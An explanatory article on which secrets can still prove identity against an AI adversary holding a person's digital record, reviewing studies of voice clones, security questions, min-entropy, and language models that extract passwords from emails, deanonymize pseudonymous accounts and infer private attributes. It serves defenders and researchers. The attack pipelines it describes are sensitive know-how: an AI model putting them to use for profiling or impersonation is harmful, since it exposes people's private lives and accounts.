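# Which secrets can still prove who you are when an AI holds your full digital record

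## What a knowledge factor is and how to tell whether it survives

People prove who they are with something they have, such as a passport or a phone, something they are, such as a face or a fingerprint, or something they know, such as a password. Security engineers call these authentication factors. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for government systems, uses the same division. A knowledge factor is something a person can show they know in order to prove their identity. Passwords and PINs are the familiar examples. Others are the name of a first pet, a code word that a family agreed on, and an old joke that a friend brings up to check who is on the phone.

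Software can now imitate voices and faces, so proving identity depends more on what people know. But AI systems can also search, link and reason over the data that exists about a person, which includes much of what they know about themselves. The problem is to identify which knowledge can still distinguish a person from an impostor who has read their entire digital record.

### How often people accept a cloned voice

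A voice clone is synthetic speech that software generates in a particular person's voice, usually from a short recording. In the newest measurement, *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The speakers were 100 public figures who speak American English. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time when the second clip was another genuine recording of the first speaker, 59% when it was a clone of that speaker, and 26% when it was a genuine recording of someone else matched for gender, age bracket and dialect group.

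Clones did even better in an earlier experiment, where listeners mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*). The researchers cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a commercial tool that costs as little as five dollars a month, and did not tell these listeners that any of the voices might be synthetic. A separate group, who did know, had to sort real voices from clones. They identified clones correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

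Detection rates vary a lot between studies, even when listeners are on their guard. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person study, 31 hearing participants detected about 90% of the clips that had manipulated audio and untouched video. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) found that 1,768 players of an online listening game detected 71% of fake speech, but only 61% of speech from commercial systems, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to get. More troublingly, players accepted genuine recordings as genuine only 64% of the time, down from 73% in a 2021 run of the same game. Listeners who have learned to distrust voices will also reject some genuine callers.

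Most of this evidence is about strangers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a short list, and research they cite finds people considerably less accurate with unfamiliar voices than with familiar ones. A parent may well do better. The evidence on relatives and friends is thin, but it is not reassuring. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which a cloned familiar voice came from a trusted phone number. The researchers call the combination "highly persuasive". Fourteen people are too few to give a reliable rate. The participants saw no immediate defence except a code word, shared among family or friends, that a scammer would find hard to infer.

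Faces are in a similar position. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic faces and voices as perceptually indistinguishable from real ones for typical people. Its participants did tell both from real ones significantly better than chance, but a check that guards a bank account needs more than better-than-chance accuracy.

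NIST forbids government systems to authenticate anyone by comparing voices (Temoshok et al.). Temoshok and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about every bodily trait, which is that these traits are not secrets, since other people can often obtain them online or without consent.

### Private is not the same as secret

The claimant is the party who asserts an identity, and the verifier is the party who checks it. In NIST's documents the verifier is a computer system, but it can also be a bank clerk or a sister answering the phone. The roles can swap when a bank calls a customer, because the bank is then the claimant and the customer should check its identity.

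NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* says a password should be strong and secret enough that an attacker could not practically guess or discover it. Many things people use as proof fall short of that. *Authenticators and Verifiers*, NIST's guidance to the previous edition of the standard, explains that the agency withdrew security questions partly because the answers are often "private but not secret".

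Private information is easy to mistake for secret information. Information is private if strangers have no business knowing it. The name of someone's primary school is private in this sense, but classmates, parents, the school and probably a social network all have it. A secret is known only to the claimant, and to the verifier if the verifier needs a copy, and nobody else can obtain it or work it out.

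For a long time, private facts worked tolerably well as secrets because collecting them took effort and most people were not worth the effort. An AI that reads quickly and cheaply removes that protection without breaking into anything. Secrets can also become merely private facts. A password texted to a spouse is still private, but copies of it are now on two phones and perhaps in a backup.

### The adversary

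Whether a knowledge factor works depends on who is trying to beat it. The adversary here is an AI system, or a person using one, that holds some or all of the claimant's full digital record: public posts, official and commercial data, breached data, private messages, files, location logs and stored audio or video. It can search whatever it holds, link pieces from different places and draw any conclusion they support. It can also imitate the claimant's voice and face and call from what looks like the claimant's number, so the knowledge factor is the only remaining check.

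The adversary also knows the procedure. If a family picks a code word by rolling dice against a published word list, the adversary has the list and knows about the dice, but doesn't know what the family rolled. Cryptographers have assumed this since the nineteenth century because procedures tend to leak and are hard to replace.

The adversary cannot read minds, recover an unrecorded conversation, or predict a fair die. Its computing power is large but finite. The definition also excludes cases where a person knowingly shares a secret. Temoshok and colleagues make the same exclusion and note that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing.

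"Nothing captured" is a strict condition. If two people agree on a word at a kitchen table, it stays out of the record only if no phone, smart speaker or meeting transcriber is storing audio in the room. If one is, the adversary has the word, even if it would have been hard to guess.

Few real attackers hold everything, so it helps to separate three grades of access:

- Public data is whatever anyone can find by searching, such as profiles, news stories, obituaries and open official registers.
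- Leaked or bought data adds breached databases and the files that data brokers sell, with old passwords, addresses and purchase histories in them.
- Everything recorded adds private messages, email, documents, location logs and stored audio and video.

A stranger with a laptop can start with public data and, with a little money or nerve, add data that others have leaked or put up for sale. Getting the full record is harder, though an intruder in someone's cloud account comes close, and a partner who knows the phone's passcode may too. The full record is still the right test for any secret that has to last, because messages that are safe this year may leak in a later breach, and the copies can't be recalled. A claim that a factor "survives" means little unless it specifies how much of the record the attacker has.

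### The chance of a right answer

Write $X$ for the secret and $z$ for the particular record that the adversary holds. (Different people have different records, so $z$ is one value of a random variable $Z$.) After studying $z$, an ideal adversary gives every candidate answer $x$ a probability $P(X=x \mid Z=z)$. It does best by trying the likeliest candidate first, so a single guess succeeds with probability

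$$\max_x P(X=x \mid Z=z).$$

If the verifier allows $k$ guesses, the chance that an adversary who knows the record gives the right answer is the sum of the $k$ largest of these probabilities. This chance is the conditional guess probability.

Suppose the secret is the name of someone's first pet. An adversary that knows nothing about the person might give the most popular name a 1% chance. Then it finds an old photograph of a child with a dog on an aunt's page, with several names in the caption, and its three best candidates move to 50%, 20% and 10%. One guess now works half the time, and three guesses work 80% of the time. The odds improved because the adversary's information, $z$, changed, even though the name is as long and unusual as before.

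The probabilities have to cover every answer that the verifier would accept. NIST points out that people recall answers approximately, such as "Central High" one day and "Central High School" the next. If the verifier accepts both, they count as one candidate, and an impostor who guesses either one succeeds with their combined probability.

Small probabilities are awkward to compare, so cryptographers convert them into bits. Min-entropy is the unpredictability of a secret, measured by the chance that the single best guess is right:

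$$H_\infty(X \mid Z=z) = -\log_2 \max_x P(X=x \mid Z=z).$$

A secret has 1 bit of min-entropy ($H_\infty$) if the best guess is right half the time, about 10 bits if it is right one time in a thousand, and about 20 if it is right one time in a million. No other guess is more likely to be right than the best one, so $k$ guesses succeed with probability at most $k \cdot 2^{-H_\infty}$.

That formula describes one person's record. A bank that wants one question for all its customers needs a version that averages over records, and Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, supplied it:

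$$\tilde{H}_\infty(X \mid Z) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_x P(X=x \mid Z=z)\right].$$

The formula averages the chances of a correct guess across customers before taking the logarithm. Suppose the record reveals the answer for half the customers and leaves the other half with 40 bits each. Averaging the bits gives 20, which overstates the security, because a thief working through the customer list would succeed half the time. Averaging the chances first gives that success rate of one half, which is 1 bit.

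Shannon entropy, the better-known measure, is misleading in a similar way even for a single secret. It is $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, the average surprise over all possible values. Shannon designed it for communication, where long-run averages matter. Suppose a secret has one particular value half the time and is otherwise uniform over $2^{40}$ other values, as could happen if half of a product's buyers keep the factory password and the rest use a random generator. The common value contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ bits. Each of the others has probability $2^{-41}$, hence 41 bits of surprise, and together they contribute $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 41 = 20.5$ bits, for a total of 21. An adversary who tries the common value first gets in immediately half the time, so the min-entropy is only 1 bit, whereas reading the Shannon entropy as a measure of guessing difficulty would suggest about two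 million tries.

Dodis and colleagues also proved that a piece of information that can take at most $2^{\lambda}$ values lowers the average min-entropy by at most $\lambda$ bits. Someone who overhears the first letter of a code word learns one of 26 values, so the leak lowers the average min-entropy by at most 4.7 bits. The bound is useless for a whole record, because a record runs to billions of bits and hardly any secret has that much entropy. Independence can still protect a secret in that case. If nothing in the record has any bearing on $X$, then $P(X=x \mid Z=z) = P(X=x)$ for every $z$, and no amount of studying the record improves the adversary's odds of guessing $X$.

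Anyone can calculate the probability of guessing a secret drawn with dice. But nobody knows the true distribution of secrets that come from a person's life or imagination, so researchers can only run attacks and count how many succeed. Apart from sampling error, that count is a lower bound on what an ideal adversary could do, and a better model next year may raise it. A successful attack is therefore strong evidence that a kind of secret is unsafe, while a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is safe.

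### Online and offline guessing

The number of guesses, $k$, depends on where the adversary tests them. In online guessing, it must submit each guess to the verifier, which can count the failures. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues requires government systems to disable an authenticator, meaning the password or device in question, after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. Agencies may set a lower limit. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The standard uses this example to explain its limit, noting that a lower one would stop more guesses but lock out more honest people, who would then need account recovery. Systems may also make the claimant wait between attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour as the failures mount.

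The limit is somewhat weaker than it looks, because it counts consecutive failures and the standard recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in successfully. An adversary that makes 99 guesses between the owner's daily logins gets about 36,000 guesses a year at a fixed password. The limit also applies to each account separately, so it does little against someone who tries a few guesses on each of a million accounts. The standard permits checks on network address, location and timing, which would catch some of these attempts, though a patient attacker can spread them out.

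When the verifier is a person on the phone, $k$ is far smaller, because most people will hang up after two or three wrong answers. But people also help the caller by accepting near misses, finishing half-remembered names and offering prompts. NIST forbids password systems from showing a stored hint to anyone who has not logged in, but nothing stops a frightened grandmother from giving hints to a caller.

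In offline guessing, the adversary checks guesses without the verifier, using data that confirms a right guess, typically a password hash. A hash is a scrambled value that a system stores in place of the password. It is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The adversary hashes one candidate after another and compares each result with the stolen value, limited only by computing power. An adversary with the full digital record may hold other data that can be used the same way, such as an encrypted backup.

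NIST requires systems to slow this down. They must mix into each hash a salt, a value chosen to differ between accounts, so that one computation cannot test a guess against every account. They must also use a hashing scheme with an adjustable amount of computation, which makes every guess slower.

The same secret can be extremely safe or nearly worthless, depending on what the adversary has stolen. Take a random secret with 40 bits of min-entropy. Online, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 11 billion chance of success. Offline, against a fast hash, an adversary testing ten billion candidates a second can try every possibility in under two minutes. If a deliberately slow hash limits the adversary to 10,000 candidates a second, the search takes about three and a half years on one machine, or about 30 hours on a thousand. If two people keep a word only in memory, there is no hash to steal, so the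 adversary has to guess online unless it overhears something it can test guesses against.

### Four ways to fail

An adversary can beat a knowledge factor in four ways. It can look up the answer if the record contains it, in which case the guess probability is close to 1 before any reasoning. It can infer the answer, as with the dog in the aunt's photograph, where nobody had labelled a name as the answer to a security question but three candidates had most of the probability. It can guess, if the record doesn't help but there are few candidates or some are much likelier than others, or if offline testing allows enough tries. Or it can capture the answer when it is used, by listening in or posing as the verifier.

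High min-entropy does not protect a secret from capture. A hundred-bit code is as easy to overhear as a pet's name, and it becomes part of $z$ once the claimant gives it to the wrong party or says it near a live microphone. If the verifier expects the same answer next time, the adversary will get it right on the first try.

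## What an AI can learn from a person's record

Two of those failures, lookup and inference, depend on how much an AI can learn from the data it holds. Ten years of a person's email, photographs and location logs can contain hundreds of thousands of items. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can search such a record for something the person wrote down and link the record to accounts the person keeps under other names. They can also infer facts that nobody wrote down and predict how the person would answer a new question.

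### Searching

The clearest test of searching a record for secrets uses the emails of Enron, the US energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. About half a million messages to and from 150 employees later became public. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used them as a stand-in for what a criminal might find on a hacked computer, and compared how well language models and a conventional scanner from Google found the passwords in them. The scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its reported finds were genuine. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its reported finds were genuine.

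The scanner cost $1.50 for the whole collection and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, which is still less than a dollar per employee. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the models are worth the extra expense if a stolen password is worth more than about 40 cents. They caution against reading much into the number of passwords, because people emailed them far more freely in 2002 than they do now, but the gap between the two methods should hold up better over time.

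The gap widens when the material isn't tidy English text. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the number of passwords the scanner found dropped to 21 for Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the language model's count stayed within 6% across languages. In 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, some of them handwritten, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while conventional software found 142. Two models also extracted the names, birth dates and addresses of one researcher's relatives from 540 photographs the researcher had taken on a phone during 2024, mostly because some of the photographs showed documents.

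Some facts are spread over many messages. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's mail as a whole and described everyone the employee wrote to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague from messages in which he discussed groceries and errands with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another. No other model in the experiment did this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices, or tens of dollars per mailbox. By then, a small model was already better at finding the Enron passwords than the original GPT-4 of 2023, at less than a hundredth of the price.

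Burying a secret among thousands of dull messages therefore adds only a few dollars to the cost of looking it up.

### Linking

People often write more freely under a pseudonym. Someone may discuss a childhood street, a first car or a sister's illness on a forum without giving their name. An impostor can use those posts only after working out who wrote them, but can then add everything in the account to that person's record.

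Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the AI's answers could be checked. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Then an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to do next, tried to identify the user. It identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) correctly, got 25 wrong, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the answers it gave were correct. The process cost between $1 and $4 per user.

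Lermen and colleagues point out that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who advertise their LinkedIn page are making little effort to hide who they are. The team also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with identifying details partly redacted. It appears to have identified nine of them. There was no list of the true names, so the researchers judged the matches by hand.

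An impersonator usually works in the opposite direction, starting with a name and looking for the person's hidden accounts. To test this, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each profile, a similarity search picked out the hundred closest accounts, and further models chose the best candidate and gave it a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence threshold high enough that 99% of the matches were right, the system found the correct account for 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

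These people had also linked their own accounts, so Lermen and colleagues ran another test without that bias. They split Reddit users' histories in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and had the system match the halves in a pool of 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts kept apart deliberately, so this figure may also be too high. Users who reveal more are much easier to match. Among people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the system matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

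The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name an author from a single piece of writing, with no web access, list of candidates or samples to compare. The test included 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews and the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. On the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

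It can do this because it absorbed those people's other writing in training. Among Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a community over the past year, its success rate was 69%. Among those with no earlier activity there, it was 2%. Someone who has published a lot can't undo this by deleting old posts, because existing models keep what they learned. A familiar way of writing is also weak evidence of identity. For 45% of the Reddit accounts that another Claude model both claimed to be familiar with and could recognise, that model could write a comment which it then attributed to the account's owner. (The researchers did not test whether human readers would do the same.)

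### Inferring

After identifying which texts belong to a person, an adversary can infer facts that none of those texts state. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Beyond Memorization*. In one of their examples, a writer complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

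The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and looked for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and place of birth. GPT-4's best guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The second figure is roughly the conditional guess probability for a verifier who allows three attempts. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on place of birth, 86.2% on location, 78.3% on age and 62.5% on income. After commercial anonymising software removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still scored about 55% on location, because slang and local customs remained.

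The percentages measure how often the models agreed with Staab and colleagues, who read the comments themselves and took their own conclusions as correct without asking the users. They also had the help of forum names and web searches, which the models did not. They tested the models only on attributes that a human reader could find and was fairly sure of. The readers found a place of birth for just 50 of the 520 profiles. So GPT-4 was very good at extracting a birthplace from comments that revealed one to a careful reader, but most profiles had no such comments.

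An adversary who starts from a name can search beyond a single forum. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that combines searching, linking and inference, and gave it only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent produced about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3 per person. Many of the facts concerned accomplishments and online accounts, but others covered career histories and personal relationships. Academics leave unusually detailed public traces, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit than to an average. In a second study, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, a version of the agent found about 68 facts per person. The volunteers checked the facts about themselves and judged 92% of them correct.

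The agent inferred private facts from individually harmless details in one volunteer's posts. It found that the weekday posts came from cafes around a workplace in one city, that the weekend posts came from another city, and that the person regularly reviewed expensive restaurants in both. From this it deduced a weekly commute and the location of the family home, and estimated the person's disposable income. The volunteer confirmed all three, none of which appeared in any single source.

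Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), six models inferred twelve attributes from invented profiles that mixed text and images, significantly more accurately than human participants did. Invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a small test in which six models had to match three written answers to authors aged 17, 28 and 45. It reports wrong attributions and badly calibrated confidence. Inference works best when a text contains specific clues, such as a local traffic rule, and is much less reliable when based only on how old the writer sounds.

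### Predicting

A model can also predict how a person would answer questions they have never answered before. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. A model then read each person's interview and predicted that person's survey answers. The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, and repeated the survey after two weeks to measure how consistently people answered.

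The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, for the main predictions. These are its results on 150 questions:

| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with age, sex, race and other demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
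| Smaller model with both, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics barely improved the models' predictions, but personal material helped, even in surprisingly small amounts. Removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. However, when participants played economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, none of the models that only read about a person predicted the choices better than assuming everyone makes the average choice.

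Two follow-ups from 2025 give very different impressions of how well a model can predict a person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* built models of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions, and the models were 87% as accurate as the people themselves were at reproducing their own answers. On a similar scale, always giving the most common answer would score about 75% in Park and colleagues' data, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* covers 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between people's answers and their models' answers averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The personalised models were only modestly more accurate than a generic model that knew nothing about the individual.

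Even this modest ability is a problem for anyone who wants to use opinions or tastes as proof of identity. Suppose a verifier stored a person's answers to ten independent survey questions and required all ten to match. At the accuracy rates in the table, the real person would pass about 10% of the time and a model with the interview and survey data about 4%. The test would work poorly mostly because the questions have few possible answers, some answers are far more popular than others, and people change their minds.

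### Lower cost or greater ability

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models do not necessarily go beyond what human investigators can do. Their system used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, but following up such clues has become cheap. Carlini and colleagues make a similar economic argument. Criminals used to choose between studying one valuable victim closely and attacking millions of people in the same crude way. Now they can study millions closely because language models can read people's data cheaply.

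Much of the evidence fits this view. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 nearly matched their human readers at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed. Chen's team also gave its targets to human experts, who found about 15 facts per person, all correct, in an average of 18 minutes. The agent found six times as many in 21 minutes but made some mistakes. Experts with a week for each target might well have found as many.

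Cheap labour is a weaker explanation when a model recognises the author of a single unsigned review. A specialist might recognise a close colleague's style, but the 2020 reviews came from 3,342 people, and the same model also recognised novelists and Reddit users from texts it had never seen. Desai and colleagues did not give human investigators the same test, so there is no measured comparison, but a person probably could not remember the writing habits of that many strangers. The cost argument seems right for searching and most linking, but it understates what models can now do with an unsigned text.

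### What leaves no trace

Every result above depends on evidence that the person, or someone around them, left behind. Claude Fable 5.2 never correctly named a reviewer it had rated as completely unfamiliar. Giving it much more time to reason about comments from unfamiliar Reddit accounts raised its success rate from zero to only about 8%. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely mostly on how people in general tend to answer. Some versions of Chen's agent found nothing in certain categories of personal information because people rarely post anything related to them.

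Suppose two people put a thousand different words in a hat, draw one, and tell nobody. Neither person's history influenced the draw, so if they keep the word out of every message and recording, the adversary's first guess will be right one time in a thousand, however good its model of them is.

A secret is protected only if it is unrecorded and unrelated to anything recorded. A word that someone thought up may never have been written down, but it can still reflect a hobby, a home town or a common habit, and password-guessing models exploit such patterns. A trace can also appear later, for instance if one of two people who share the word texts the other to ask whether it was the one about the lake.

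People are poor judges of how much they have given away. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, showed snippets of text to 240 US participants and asked what a language model could infer from them. They did only a little better than chance. A person's confidence that nobody could work out a secret is therefore weak evidence that the secret is safe. How the secret came about is better evidence. People can check whether they chose a word at random, for example by drawing it from a hat, but they can't check everything their messages imply.

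## Biographical facts as proof of identity

A biographical fact is a detail of a person's life, such as a birthplace or a first pet's name, used as proof of identity. Companies and government agencies ask for such facts in two ways. One is the security question. A user opening an account picks a question such as "What is your mother's maiden name?" from a list and types an answer, which the company stores. Anyone who later gives the same answer can reset the password, or at least get closer to doing so.

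The other is the generated question, which the user doesn't have to set up in advance. The verifier, or a company it hires, writes the question from a credit file or an account history. The user might have to say which of four streets they once lived on, or which lender financed their car. An agency can therefore question someone it has never dealt with before.

Few people post facts such as the name of their car lender, which makes generated questions harder to answer from public posts, but the verifier gets the correct answers from a database that other people may also have bought, borrowed or stolen. With a security question, the verifier has only the answer the user typed, but other people or records usually hold the same fact. A mother's maiden name is on her marriage certificate, and an aunt has photographs of the family dog. An adversary with the full record can look up many of these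 answers and infer others, as GPT-4 did with birthplaces. Some facts exist only in people's memories, but a bank can't check those unless the customer registers them first.

### What acquaintances and strangers could guess

Security questions performed badly long before language models. *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used to reset email passwords. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers. Trusted partners guessed 28% of the answers for Microsoft's Hotmail, according to the trade magazine CIO. Participants themselves forgot 20% of their answers within six months. The study was fairly small, with 130 people according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Study Shows "Secret Questions" Are Too Easily Guessed*.

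A stranger could also guess 13% of the answers within five attempts by trying those most popular among the other participants. Schechter and colleagues attribute part of this to the participants living in the same area. When users wrote their own questions, as Google then allowed, a stranger could still guess the answer within five attempts 15% of the time.

The best-known victim was Sarah Palin, whose Yahoo account an intruder took over in 2008, while she was running for US vice-president. Her security questions asked for her date of birth and where she met her husband, according to slides by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues on Google's security questions. The student accused of the break-in said he needed less than an hour of online research, CIO reported. Few people were as exposed in 2008, because journalists had written about Palin's life in unusual detail. An AI agent can now do that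 kind of research on an ordinary person for a few dollars.

This undermines the assumption, reasonable at the time, that researching a single victim is powerful but impossible to scale up. Bonneau, Just and Matthews (2010) made that assumption in *What's in a Name?*, so they concentrated on attackers who try popular answers on thousands of accounts. They collected public statistics on the names of people, pets and places, including 269 million names from Facebook profiles. They found that for most kinds of name, an attacker with three guesses per account would get into at least one account in about 80. Names in some populations are much easier to guess. Their figures imply that guessing "Kim" for a South Korean surname would be right about 22% of the time.

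Even slight knowledge of the victim makes guessing easier. By the same figures, an adversary with three guesses finds an American's first name about 4% of the time, but about 12% of the time if it knows the person is a man born in the 1950s. Knowing the rough age of a victim's father can therefore triple the chance of guessing his name. Official records sometimes make guessing unnecessary. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite an earlier finding that birth and marriage records reveal the mother's maiden name for at least 30% of Texans.

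### What Google's users typed

Name statistics are only a rough guide to the answers people give to security questions. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed hundreds of millions of answers from Google users, along with about 11 million attempts to recover accounts, mostly to see how well users remembered their answers. The table shows an attacker's chances of guessing the answer when they know only the question and the user's language. Most of the figures come from Bursztein and Caron's summary in *New Research* (2015), on Google's security blog.

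| Question | Users' language | Guesses | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent flyer number | English | 1 | 4.2% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean | 10 | 43% |

An attacker doesn't need Google's database to find the popular answers, such as pizza for English speakers' favourite food. For *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, researchers asked 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site two of the questions, which took less than a day and cost $100. According to a summary of the paper, the replies were a very effective guide to the answers Google's users had given.

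A single guess at a user's frequent flyer number should almost never work, because airlines give each member a different number. It worked 4.2% of the time because many users had entered something false, and a lot of them had entered the same false answer. In a survey by Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 37% of the people who admitted to giving fake answers said they had done it to make the answers harder to guess. Overall, faking made answers easier to guess, because people disguise their answers in predictable ways. A randomly generated answer would be much stronger, but it would be a second password to store or memorise rather than a biographical fact.

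Honest users also struggled with these questions. 40% of English-speaking US users could not recall their answers when they needed to, whereas reset codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time. Recall was worst for the questions with the most varied answers. Users remembered their library card number 22% of the time and their frequent flyer number 9% of the time, Bursztein and Caron report. Tastes also change, and users could give their registered favourite food 74% of the time after a month but only 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*. An AI with a decade of someone's restaurant bookings and grocery orders might work out what they liked in 2016 more reliably than they could remember it.

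A verifier can make guessing harder by refusing some popular answers. Bonneau, Just and Matthews calculated that if a verifier rejected 10% of surname answers, mostly the most common ones, an attacker's success rate with three guesses would fall by a factor of about 12. The burden would fall almost entirely on people with common names in the family. For example, the verifier would turn away someone whose mother was born a Smith 94% of the time and ask that person a different question. Refusing answers helps considerably against an attacker who knows only which names are popular, but not against one who looks the name up.

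### A pet's name before and after a photograph

The question about a first pet's name most clearly shows how much finding a single fact can matter, because some US cities publish their pet licences. In Los Angeles, the most common pet name is Lucky. Based on the figures in *What's in a Name?*, one guess would be right about 1.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 6.4 bits of min-entropy, and three guesses would succeed about 3.3% of the time. Licensed pets are not quite the same as first pets, but these rates are a reasonable starting point.

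Suppose Anna's first pet was a dog called Biscuit. She is safer against a stranger than someone whose dog was called Lucky, because the stranger will try Lucky first. Then the adversary finds a photograph on a cousin's public page captioned "Anna and Biscuit, 1994". Now it only has to decide whether Biscuit was Anna's first pet, rather than a later one or the cousin's, instead of picking from thousands of names. Anna looks about five years old in the picture, so the adversary estimates that guessing Biscuit has, say, a 60% chance of working. This lowers the min-entropy from 6.4 bits to about 0.7. If the verifier allows two more guesses, trying Lucky and Buddy adds less than one percentage point to that chance.

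If the adversary also has the family's messages, it can search them for mentions of the dog. Suppose it finds a message in which Anna's mother calls Biscuit "our first". That might raise the probability to 98%, which leaves about 0.03 bits.

Anna had no part in the leak. Her cousin posted the photograph and her mother wrote the message, so deleting her own accounts would not have removed either.

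### Questions generated from files

Generated questions failed publicly in 2015 at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its website let taxpayers download transcripts of their past returns after they entered details such as a social security number and date of birth, then answered questions about their financial history. In May 2015 the agency announced that thieves had tried about 200,000 accounts and got into about half of them by passing these checks with personal data obtained elsewhere. It took the service offline, and later reviews raised the number of affected taxpayers to more than 700,000.

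Criminals with leaked or bought data answered generated questions successfully about half the time, before language models could help them. This is a rare measurement of such questions against real criminals. An adversary that also has the victim's email would probably succeed more often.

NIST withdrew security questions from its standard in 2017. It gives two reasons besides the answers being private rather than secret. People give the same answers to many sites, so a breach at one exposes the others. Sites also often have to store the answers unhashed, because users may not repeat them word for word, so a thief who steals the database can read them directly instead of guessing them offline. After a leak, users can't change their birthplace as they would a password.

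Temoshok, whose name appears first on NIST's current standard, blamed data breaches for the weakness of generated questions. He told PYMNTS, a payments news site, that breaches had made the underlying information "pretty much publicly available". According to the same article, US government auditors had urged six federal agencies to strengthen their online identity checks.

In the 2025 edition's volume on identity proofing, the process of establishing who a new user is, Temoshok and colleagues forbid using personal knowledge to verify identity. They also require verifiers to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were correct, since thieves use that feedback to correct stolen data. An identity service may still ask questions about personal knowledge as part of its fraud management, where a wrong answer can raise suspicion, though a right one presumably doesn't prove anything.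 According to NIST, the standard's password rules also forbid systems from prompting users with questions such as the name of their first pet when they choose a password.

The IRS still uses biographical questions to verify identity. Its handbook for tax preparers, Publication 1345 (December 2025 edition), covers the form on which a client authorises a preparer to sign and file a return electronically. If the client signs that form electronically through the preparer's software, the software must ask knowledge-based questions, which a credit reporting company can generate from the client's credit report. If the client fails three times, the preparer must get a handwritten signature.

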